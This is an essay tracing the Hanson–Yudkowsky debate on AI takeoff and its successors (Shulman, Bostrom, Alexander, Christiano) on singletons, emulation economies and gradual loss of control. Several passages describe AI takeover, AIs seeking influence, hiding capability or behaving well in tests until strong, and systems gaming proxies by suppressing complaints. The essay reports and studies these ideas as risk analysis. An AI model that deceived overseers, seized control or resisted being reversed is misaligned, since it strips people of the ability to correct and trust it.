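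The discussion soon turned to war in general. Hanson told Shulman that his comments read like "crazy paranoid rants", compared him to Dr. Strangelove, and asked whether any social scientist found his claims remotely plausible. Miller, an economist, said yes. He imagined ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them could live longest by killing the rest. He argued that a universe with limited usable energy might put everyone in the same position if people could live for as long as their energy lasted. He thought war is rare today mostly because it does not benefit those who wage it.

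Hanson replied that emulation was nothing like nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He expected firms and nations to adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of working. Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible. He thought an arms race over a winner-take-all technology could end safely if the competitors agreed on treaties backed by inspection, or if everyone trusted the leading developer, and he preferred the treaties.

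### The American and Chinese dilemma

Miller's guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", explains why governments might start racing long before ems were useful. Proving that an em works might take only a thousand hours of computing, so a group with $300 million could rent off-peak time on hardware worth roughly $3 billion. The em might take ten seconds to have a thought that takes a person one, and nobody could make money from it. But because computers kept getting cheaper, everyone would then expect cheap ems within their lifetimes.

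Miller suspected that governments would then spend trillions on their own emulation projects. The American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that everyone slow down enough to make the new minds friendly. Yet each would be better off taking huge risks to win, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The American payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

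| | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

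The result changes if losing control of the new minds would also be a disaster for the winner. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for racing against a slow rival from 4 to 2, and the other numbers stay the same. Each side then does best by copying the other, going slowly if it expects restraint and racing if it expects a race. Miller's argument depends on the first set of payoffs. With the second set, the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other, and better information about the danger could prevent the race.

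He hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the American military could afford to go slowly. Given China's growth rate, he did not expect humanity to be so lucky. Hanson commented that there need not be a "race" to "win" and promised a post on the subject. Miller asked him to consider what John von Neumann would do. Von Neumann, one of the century's leading mathematicians, had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

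### Supply chains and autarky

Before Hanson's post appeared, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect unstable races in "Total Nano Domination", dated 27 November. He first conceded that computers had not let anyone take over the world. People used them to build better computers, but no country kept a large lead, since every maker of software needed other people's chips and electricity. He thought molecular nanotechnology might be different. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed factories that assemble products atom by atom, and such a factory could make its own parts and solar cells, and so replace much of its supply chain.

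Yudkowsky did not claim that the first group to build a self-copying machine would win. The machine might spread across the Earth in two days, but its owners would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. Self-copying would also arrive gradually. A machine might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. With 25 countries at slightly different stages and nuclear missiles to deter attack, perhaps no country would ever gain a sudden military advantage.

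He thought ems would make this balance much less stable. Suppose nanotechnology already exists, and one state has ems that can do research a day before anyone else. On nanotech hardware, they might run at 10,000 times human speed. One hour would then give them about a year of working time to fix their own faults and raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour would give them about eleven years, which might be enough to reach a million times human speed and begin work on greater intelligence.

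Even a minor invention could then be dangerous. If a state finds a way to make its ems think 50% faster and its rivals copy it 50 minutes later, the delay lasts about a year for minds running at 10,000 times human speed. In that time the faster ems gain an extra half-year of research, and they may find further improvements before the rivals catch up. In 2008, a laboratory result that promised a 50% improvement needed a new factory before it could affect anyone. Yudkowsky argued more generally that the more of its own production and research a group controls, the less stable any race becomes, even if all the competitors start level.

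He did not believe the whole scenario, and expected that someone would use such powerful computers to build an unfriendly AI first. He also allowed that if ems arrived while computers were still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. Hanson soon said that the change could be fairly smooth if people learned to scan and model brains well before computers became cheap enough. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already very cheap, one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. Both men therefore thought the risk of a single winner in emulation depended heavily on which technology came last.

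Hanson answered the argument about supply chains with "Dreams of Autarky", an excerpt from an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and he thought futurists often expected too much of it. They imagined space colonies that produced nearly everything they needed, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and few people wanted those. Drexler's factory would have to manage its own quality control, waste and errors without human help, which would take much better AI than anyone had. He counted a local intelligence explosion as another example, since a small group would have to keep advancing without everyone else's advances.

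Hanson suspected that people still think in terms of small tribes, which supplied most of their own needs. He wrote that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but that small groups that traded were also improving and remained far ahead.

Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase by degrees, as it had in DNA sequencing, but said most of the benefit would come at the end, because a factory cannot run at full speed until the last human has left the line. Hanson replied that a fully automated factory could still buy its parts, and that different groups might each automate one stage of production and ship their products to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers do most of their own calculations, even though sending data to distant specialised chips would cost very little.

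Hanson's history is good evidence that isolation puts a group at a disadvantage, and it is a strong reason to doubt that a small firm of humans would outgrow the world. It is weaker evidence against a project staffed by fast ems. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-day delivery takes 27 years of em time. Such a group might accept very inefficient production at home to avoid waiting. But it would still face some delays, because building a machine or running an experiment takes time at home too.

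### Does expecting a war cause one?

Hanson published the post he had promised, "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November. He argued that any new technology can look like a conflict, since some people gain more than others and a few lose, and that any conflict can look like a total war. People who believe the other side will accept nothing short of total victory conclude that they must never cooperate with it and must put everything into winning. Hanson called such a war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. It need not involve fighting at first, since a group may do better by growing quietly and converting its resources into weapons at the end.

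A major new technology raises the stakes by making the outcome less certain, which helps whoever is behind and threatens whoever is ahead. This is a problem for Miller's hope that a large American lead would calm the race, because the side that is far behind has the most to gain from a gamble.

Hanson accepted that a group that thought it was in a total war might turn an emulation breakthrough into overwhelming military power, and that other groups with good evidence of this might have to respond in kind. But most conflicts take place under peace and property law, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt others much. He wanted emulation firms to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another. He also asked people not to discuss emulation in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign of hostile plans. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technological races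 because they misjudged which ones they could win and how much being first mattered.

Yudkowsky disliked the term. He spoke of "winner-take-all" technologies and said that he would never have used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war". He then distinguished three kinds of technology:

1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if the competitors share nothing.
2. Progress is somewhat steep. One competitor will pull ahead and dominate if they keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share.
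3. Progress includes sudden jumps, or is naturally hard to share. Even after years of sharing, one competitor may make a discovery that lets it take over the world.

He held that expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He put nanotechnology in that case and AI in the third. If he was right about AI, Hanson's appeal for trust would not be enough, because the option of taking over would arise no matter how peaceful everyone had been. An unfriendly AI that valued trade at 10 and control of the universe at 1,000 would choose control.

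This is a good answer to the claim that winner-take-all outcomes come only from suspicion, but it does not fully answer Hanson's fear of war. Even in the first case, where nobody can dominate and expectations cannot produce a world ruler, a government that wrongly expects a rival to take over may attack it. Hanson said that he had not yet seen an argument that AI belonged in the third group, and that anyone who thought AI so different from every earlier technology needed a very good one.

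### What each feared from the other's remedy

On 30 November Yudkowsky replied with "Singletons Rule OK", asking why Hanson reacted so strongly to winner-take-all scenarios. By a winner-take-all technology he meant one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not anyone takes that option and whatever they do with it. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson resisted the evidence for a local explosion because he saw only catastrophe beyond it, and he asked Hanson to work out what he would do if such an explosion were possible.

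Yudkowsky thought the abhorrent future was the one without a singleton. If many powers could attack one another, they would put huge resources into defence. Without a central system of property rights, they would race to burn the cosmic commons, as in Hanson's own model of space colonisation. Nobody could stop a sadist from owning a computer the size of a solar system and torturing a vast population of captive minds inside it. He argued that any world that reliably prevents slavery must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers.

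He did not insist on an AI as ruler. If minds could not improve quickly enough for one to take over, he would try to have ems set up a constitution, built into the computers they ran on, that gave a majority final control. He would also accept a world without a singleton if it had stable protections against the worst outcomes.

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. He said that if he knew he was already in such a war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought this was no plan at all, and that anyone who came to expect large local jumps should look for ways to avoid the war. He gave the example of regulations that would slow AI and favour enhancing human minds, though he did not endorse them.

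Hanson then objected more directly that a project that announces it will build an AI and let it take over the world has, in effect, declared war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he had not stabbed anyone, that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to a supermarket, and that he had nothing against luxury or internal dissent. He had also tried to reduce conflict between projects. Two projects that plan to impose different systems, such as libertarianism and social democracy, have reason to fear each other, but they can more easily join forces if both plan to build an AI that works out what humanity as a whole would want.

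Hanson compared an AI project planning to take over to a human about to step on an ant. The human may hardly be trying, but an ant that understood would see total war. If the human has badly underestimated the ant, announcing the plan could get the human hurt. So if AIs cannot easily take over, projects that announce that intention could "induce serious and harmful conflict". Good intentions do not remove this danger, since outsiders cannot check them and may not want even a benevolent ruler.

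Miller thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods. Hanson claimed that no group would dominate soon after ems appeared, while Yudkowsky was describing the time around an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if many years separated the two events. That would not settle whether projects should share their work in the meantime.

In "Stuck In Throat", posted the same day, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it, including its conclusion that if nobody can stop other AI projects, the only reasonable course is to be first with a friendly AI. He did not dispute that conclusion, and later said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if the argument's assumptions were true. Of those assumptions, he found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, far faster than other teams could react. He also asked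 whether fast ems, if they came first, could monitor and manage an AI foom.

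## 2010–2016: how the two pictures became singleton and multipolar scenarios

When Hanson asked in 2008 how an em economy could lead to a totalitarian world, Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several posts to explain it. Two years later, he took up the subject in a short paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010). He argued that competition among ems would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies in which each member is ready to die for the group's aims. In January 2010, he had made the same argument about intelligent software in general to an Oxford audience, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010).

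### Copies that will die for one another

Ems that don't mind deletion can do more work. Suppose a firm saves an em's state when it is rested and alert. For each short job the firm starts a fresh copy, deletes it afterwards and gives the hardware to the next copy, so no copy is tired, bored or asleep. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. The firm could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

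Shulman thought some people already held views that would let them accept such a life. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Even a selfish em would want its copies devoted to each other. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A gets more of what it wants when B and C care equally about each other too.

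Shulman expected superorganisms to become most of the population in a subsistence economy, where slightly better ems outbid the rest. A government could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a state that allowed them would soon outgrow one that did not.

His most alarming example is a war between two powers. Either can destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the victim's weapons would still kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find a 90% chance of death terrible, but for a superorganism these losses would be no worse than routine deletion, because it could replace the dead once it had built new hardware from the spoils of war. The example assumes that completely destroying the other power would leave useful spoils, and that the attacker would still have the industry to use them.

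As in Shulman's 2008 scenario, copies of one trusted em could also staff an entire army, police force and civil service. He thought this made a singleton easier to form, which increased the risk of one with terrible values but reduced the risk of endless competition. Rival superorganisms might even form a singleton by treaty, sending joint inspection teams with copies from every lineage into one another's territory. Any team member could report a violation, but only in short public messages, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that it could not take secrets home. Shulman recommended choosing and testing the first ems carefully, because their values could shape everything that followed.

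Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain. Small teams share values much more closely than nations do, which suggests that the difficulty grows with size. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a group that keeps restarting one em gives up having the best em for each job. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains more easily. For example, an em could agree before copying itself that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. He concluded that ems might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but nothing the size of a civilisation.

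This is a good reason to doubt that one lineage would absorb all the others. But it is not an objection to Shulman's proposed treaty, under which each lineage would keep its own values and rely on inspection. Hanson's contracts would also need someone to enforce them, and he did not explain why loyal copies would be a poor choice.

### What the Jane Street debate clarified

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky again argued about a single AI project, in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. They discussed a scenario Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines its own insights with published ones and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to a James Bond villain who out-invents the world from an island.

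Despite the comparison, he thought that somebody should work on the problem, and he accepted that a machine vastly smarter than any million people would be dangerous. When an audience member asked about speed, he also agreed that a faster takeoff was more likely to be local if everything else kept its previous speed. But a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month, so whether a takeoff is local depends on how fast the project moves compared with everyone else.

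After the debate, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If only one insight matters, the team that finds it can get far ahead of the others. But if two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, neither is far ahead, and each team's insights leak to the other.

Yudkowsky guessed that people needed about ten more insights, each as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, before they could build the AI. Hanson had earlier imagined an AI that, once built, finds twenty insights that each double its abilities. That would make it a million times more capable, which he thought was still not enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two insights might be enough once the AI was built. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, it would complete a year of thinking in about 31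 seconds. Hanson answered that rival teams would have fast machines in their basements too.

He later listed six pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky had given for powerful insights still to be found, and answered each one:

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others | Clever people marry one another, or some brains have more resources overall |
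| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Brains trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in practice |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Language and free hands let humans build up culture |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Few animal species will take orders, however clever they are |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not new brains |
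| Researchers who aim at general AI focus on architecture | They are a small group, and universities discourage large projects that combine a lot of content |

Hanson's weakest answer was to Yudkowsky's question of whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson said only that they could do many things in human society, and that even laboratories have many roles that need little intelligence. This does not explain why no chimpanzee has ever made a discovery in physics.

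Yudkowsky also asked for an example of an industry where a few leading firms trade discoveries with each other but keep them from everyone else. He knew only of research that people publish and research that firms keep private. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where firms lose secrets when employees leave and gain them when new ones arrive. Yudkowsky replied that this was a side effect rather than a trade, and that organisations willing to pay for secrecy, such as the US National Security Agency, do keep their secrets. An AI project could follow either model, so we can't tell from the general history of industry how much it would leak.

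Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis by Shulman in which whoever has ems that run 10% faster soon controls the whole market. Hanson answered that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded this for real markets because they are inefficient. He had just cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst ones took ten years to go out of business. This counts against the idea that superorganisms would quickly displace everyone else, although weak competitors might fail sooner in a market of fast ems.

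The debate had been about whether one AI would win. Near the end, Yudkowsky noted that he and Hanson had not discussed whether a takeoff shared among many AIs might still be bad for people, whose brains nobody could upgrade.

### Two extremes, side by side

The e-book of 2013 includes a summary of the debate by Kaj Sotala. Sotala compared a project that improves itself to a computer program that engineers can speed up only in part. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain as

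1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

where *f* is the share of the work that speeds up and *n* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project does half of the work behind its progress and becomes ten times better at it. Its overall progress is then only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in its own half could ever more than double it. A project that did 95% of the work would be 6.9 times faster, with a limit of 20. The formula supports the view that the two men had nearly shared in 2008, that a project must do most of its own work to outrun the world.

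Sotala also repeated Hanson's evidence that the advantage of moving first has shrunk. When farming reached places such as Europe, invading farmers supplied only about 20% to 50% of the later population, because the locals copied them. Western Europe, which started the industrial revolution, fell from about 18% of the world's population in 1500 to 4% by 2007. But population is a poor measure of industrial success, and Hanson accepted that Western Europe had gained more in output.

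In a comment in June 2012, Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person insists that the future will be like their favourite precedent, and said that Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied in February 2013 with "Foom Debate, Again". He denied having one true analogy and said that history gave him only a weak starting estimate. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had increased suddenly and lastingly only three times, so one more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, was unlikely to cause a foom. Taken literally, three out of perhaps sixty factors is 5%, which is more than the 1% he had allowed in 2008. However, none of the three accelerations came from a single small team, so a local explosion should be less likely than 5%.

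That May Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked why the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. His answer was the same as Hanson's, that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already learned. Yudkowsky then described two extreme kinds of takeoff:

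| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | AIs are too different to trade improvements | AIs are similar and trade freely |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of an AI's progress | Mostly its own work | Mostly other people's and AIs' work |
| Very large minds | Stay united | Split into parts with their own goals |
| A lead of a few days | Grows until the leader can shut down its rivals | Stays small, because laggards catch up |
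| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

These features need not occur together, but Yudkowsky thought speed could override the rest. If a simple trick produced superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds, no rival would find it in that time. He admitted even he did not find this plausible, but used it to show why he leaned towards the local extreme. He expected the returns from self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh most of the other uncertainties.

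He did not think the global extreme would be safe, because people still could not install the discoveries that AIs traded. Humans would be like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment, and AIs would have little reason to help them unless they cared about people for their own sake. The choice of goals would matter in both cases. In a local takeoff, the outcome would depend entirely on the leading project, while in a global one each additional Friendly AI would improve the outcome, though somebody would still have to work out how to build the first.

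### Bostrom puts both in one book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two scenarios to a much wider audience. Its chapter on takeoff speed uses a simple equation for a system's intelligence, *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *O* is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. If people supply a fixed amount of effort and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence, *I*, grows linearly. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* = *cI* and *R* is constant, growth is exponential. If *R* falls as the system improves, growth is faster still, but if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear again.

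The equation therefore cannot predict an explosion without some knowledge of *R*. Bostrom gave several reasons why *R* might be low at the decisive moment. Researchers might be missing only one insight, and finding it could suddenly give a program with almost no general ability a great deal of it. Enough cheap hardware might already exist to run the finished program at high speed. A machine that could read with understanding might also absorb much of what people have written. This partly answers Hanson's claim that content matters more than architecture, because the machine could collect content that already existed. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years more likely than one lasting decades or centuries.

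Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In past races for nuclear weapons and rockets, rivals were usually months or years apart, so if a takeoff lasts only days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it lasts decades, many projects would take part. A decisive lead does not have to produce a singleton. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom attributed such restraint partly to uncertainty, internal disagreement and the limited value people place on ever greater gains, and warned that an AI might lack all of these.

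Bostrom reached much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky about the scenario with a single winner. He argued that most final goals would give a superintelligence reasons to acquire resources and prevent interference. Like Yudkowsky, he doubted that tests could show an AI was safe, since it might behave well only until it was strong.

In his chapter on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom considered what happens if no project wins. He compared workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about two million by the early 1950s, because engines had become cheaper. Human wages could likewise fall below subsistence, though like Hanson he thought owners of capital could still become richer. He put their share of world income at about 30%, and if machines did all the work, they would receive nearly all of a much larger income. People with no capital would depend on charity or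 redistribution. In the long run, population growth could bring even the owners back to subsistence.

Bostrom imagined digital workers who begin each shift from the same saved state and end when the work is done. He returned to his 2004 fear that competition might eliminate consciousness, and called the result "a Disneyland without children".

He did not expect a multipolar world to be permanent. An economy of ems might later invent a programmed superintelligence, giving someone a second chance at a decisive advantage. Superorganisms might grow until one dominated, or the competing powers might form a singleton by treaty if they could find a way to enforce it. One scenario can therefore follow the other, and surviving the multipolar stage would not remove the danger from a single AI.

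Bostrom credited several ideas to the debaters. He named Hanson as the source of the growth eras and their doubling times, and cited him on the economics of copied workers. He cited Shulman on superorganisms. He took two ideas from Yudkowsky, the point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes animals and machines, and a scenario in which an AI orders proteins by mail to build nanotechnology. He also discussed Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want after full reflection.

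Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. Bostrom's growth equation resembles the one in Shulman's 2008 post, and both describe a process whose output drives further growth, but economists had long used such equations. Bostrom's argument about good behaviour in tests resembles Yudkowsky's, but anyone who imagines a deceptive AI could reach it independently. Some ideas also passed from Bostrom to Shulman. Bostrom had written about singletons and runaway evolution several years before the 2008 debate, and Shulman's 2010 paper cites him on both.

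Hanson read *Superintelligence* when it appeared and thought it hardly addressed his main objection. He regarded intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many specialised modules. To outgrow the world, a project would need much better versions of thousands of modules, while everyone else was also trying to improve theirs. He did not think a project as large as those that built nuclear weapons could do this. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging "an industry" by himself and ordering the town to bow before it. Hanson praised Bostrom's analysis of what would follow a foom, but said the book assumed a foom was likely without arguing for it.

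The reasons Bostrom gives in the chapter on takeoff speed mostly explain why progress could be fast. Cheap hardware and a large library of text would help every project, so they do not show why one would pull ahead. Bostrom relied mainly on the usual time gap between rivals to explain that, but the gap is decisive only if the takeoff is shorter than the gap.

### Competition as the enemy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, presented competition itself as the threat in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He used it for "multipolar traps", situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up with a result nobody wanted.

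In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they lose all their profits. A filter that costs $300 a month would stop a farm's waste. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra pollution. Every owner has the same reason to disconnect, and if they all do, they earn nothing.

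Alexander argued that competition of this kind tends to destroy anything that does not help people compete. He named four things that limit this destruction: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. Technology could weaken the first three. An em does not need sleep or a childhood, for example, and a firm run by machines may need no human customers. He drew on *Superintelligence* to describe the possible result, including an economy in which nobody is conscious. His remedy was a superintelligence, which he compared to a gardener, with human values and enough power to end the competition.

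The essay makes Shulman's and Bostrom's fear vivid by showing that people can fall into such a trap without being malicious or stupid. But most of its examples could be solved without a world ruler. A local authority would save the lake by fining farms without filters. Only traps that cover the whole world need a worldwide solution, and states have sometimes agreed on one by treaty. Alexander's remedy also has Yudkowsky's original problem, because it depends on getting the gardener's values right, and no competitor will be left to correct a mistake.

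### The same world without the alarm

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described the crowded world with far less alarm. In his main scenario, most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive people. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ems live in a few dense cities and work most of their waking hours for wages near subsistence. Many copies exist for only a few hours, to do one task. Humans lose nearly all their jobs and live on their investments.

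Hanson wanted to describe this world before judging it. He pointed out that ems living at subsistence need not be miserable, because simulated food, homes and scenery cost almost nothing, and ems need not feel hunger or pain. He also repeated his 2008 view that people from earlier eras would have found modern life repugnant too. He predicted much of what Bostrom and Alexander feared, including copies that end after a short job, but he counted the lives of a vast number of mostly willing workers in this world's favour.

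Alexander reviewed the book in 2016 and admired it, but thought Hanson had kept the ems too human. He argued that once minds are software, their owners can try to edit them, and competition will favour whatever makes them work harder. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families, and its customers drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, workers and manager with algorithms, and each change raises profits. Eventually the shareholders are automated banks, the batteries go into lorries that supply other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing although it no longer serves anyone.

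Hanson had limited this problem by assuming that people would understand too little about brains to change them much, and that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. But ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience two years as two thousand, and their best researchers would have good reason to spend that time learning how to edit minds.

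## Since 2018: dangers separated from takeoff speed

The 2008 debate linked a fast takeoff to a single AI with the wrong goals, and a slower or more widely shared takeoff to competition and low wages. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the world gradually, with many firms and states taking part, but still thought people could lose control to systems with the wrong goals.

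### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration that many people share, and thought the second more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone should build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That weaker AI would already speed up growth and give its owners almost as much military strength as the more powerful one would. The incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly, and its rivals would be nearly as well equipped.

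Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose output rises from 100 to 200 over four years, to 400 over the next two, and to 800 in the year after that. This is a slow takeoff, although output grows eightfold in seven years. If output instead rises from 100 to 112 over four years and then to 230 in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. The research group AI Impacts notes that Bostrom had reserved the word "slow" in *Superintelligence* for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

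Hanson's own forecast might count as fast by Christiano's test, because a jump to monthly or weekly doublings within a few years may leave no time for a four-year doubling. But nobody takes over the world in Hanson's scenario. Christiano links speed to concentration in his opening contrast, but his test measures only speed.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about takeoff. Scott Alexander summarised the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He treated Christiano as Hanson's successor, although Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Alexander described Hanson as having expected gradual change over decades or centuries. That description covers the 2008 disagreement over speed but omits the one over concentration, which Hanson had cared about more.

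Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. In 2008 Hanson had explained human dominance by the lack of leakage between species. Christiano instead argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would soon make any easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people were general enough to do that too, so general ability might still arrive suddenly. Alexander thought afterward that the chimpanzee comparison should carry little weight.

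They also returned to recursive self-improvement. According to Alexander, Christiano replied that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. If Yudkowsky's multiplication factor *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to 10 in total, counting itself, and if *k* is 0.99, it leads to 100. If *k* rises gradually, people will therefore see large effects before the process sustains itself. But if a single insight raises *k* from 0.5 to 1.01, the last system before the explosion will only have doubled each gain, and people will have had little warning.

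Another reason Yudkowsky expected little warning is that AI could progress at a steady rate and still change society suddenly. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy, and a deceptive AI might hide how capable it was, so economic output might barely change before a disaster.

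Alexander thought the expected speed of takeoff should affect what people work on now. If takeoff were fast, researchers would have to solve the problem of an AI's goals in advance, without trial and error. A slow takeoff would give them time to test weaker systems, but the outcome would then depend on ordinary competition among states and firms, which nobody controls.

### Losing control a little at a time

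In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways that a gradual takeoff could go wrong. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever scores best. It helps less with goals they cannot measure. For example, an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

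The gap matters because institutions already rely on measurable proxies for what people care about. An automated police force might aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security. At first this makes people safer, but later the force scores better by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers merely persuade them that their money affects the world.

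People can repair each proxy for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, so they automate the repairs too, and the automated repairs are also optimized for something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano did not expect a clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

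Ben Garfinkel, another AI risk researcher, thought history was evidence against this story. Since the industrial revolution, societies have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has improved. This is a fair reason for doubt, but people could understand and correct those proxies. Christiano's argument is about the point when they no longer can.

The second failure is closer to Yudkowsky's. Training searches through many possible ways for a system to think and keeps those that perform well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would also perform well in training, because good performance is how it gains influence, so its score would not distinguish it from a system that really wants to help. Giving more power to systems that seem nice would reward them for seeming nice, whether or not they are. Christiano did not know how often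 training would produce influence-seekers. They are more likely because a wide range of goals would lead to influence-seeking, but training changes systems gradually and might settle on roughly the right goals before the systems are clever enough to pretend.

Influence-seeking systems would be useful and harmless while people could still replace them. Their incentives would change once society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano thought people would probably lose control during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. It might also happen quietly, with generals finding that automated systems no longer follow their orders.

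In this scenario, unlike in a local explosion, many systems become stronger together, and none needs a decisive lead. Christiano expected a fast enough takeoff to cause much the same problems inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He said none of his concerns were new.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He imagined humanity delegating its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Together they would be much more powerful than humans, do nearly everything in the world, and not want the change undone. Yudkowsky had feared in 2008 that many AIs might jointly leave humans behind, and in Christiano's scenario this could begin with ordinary business.

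### Hanson's reply from the economics of agents

Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), arguing that Christiano's fear did not fit the research on agents. He recalled telling Yudkowsky that foom did not fit the research on economic growth, and complained that although AI risk had since attracted many more people, almost none of them had taken an interest in that critique.

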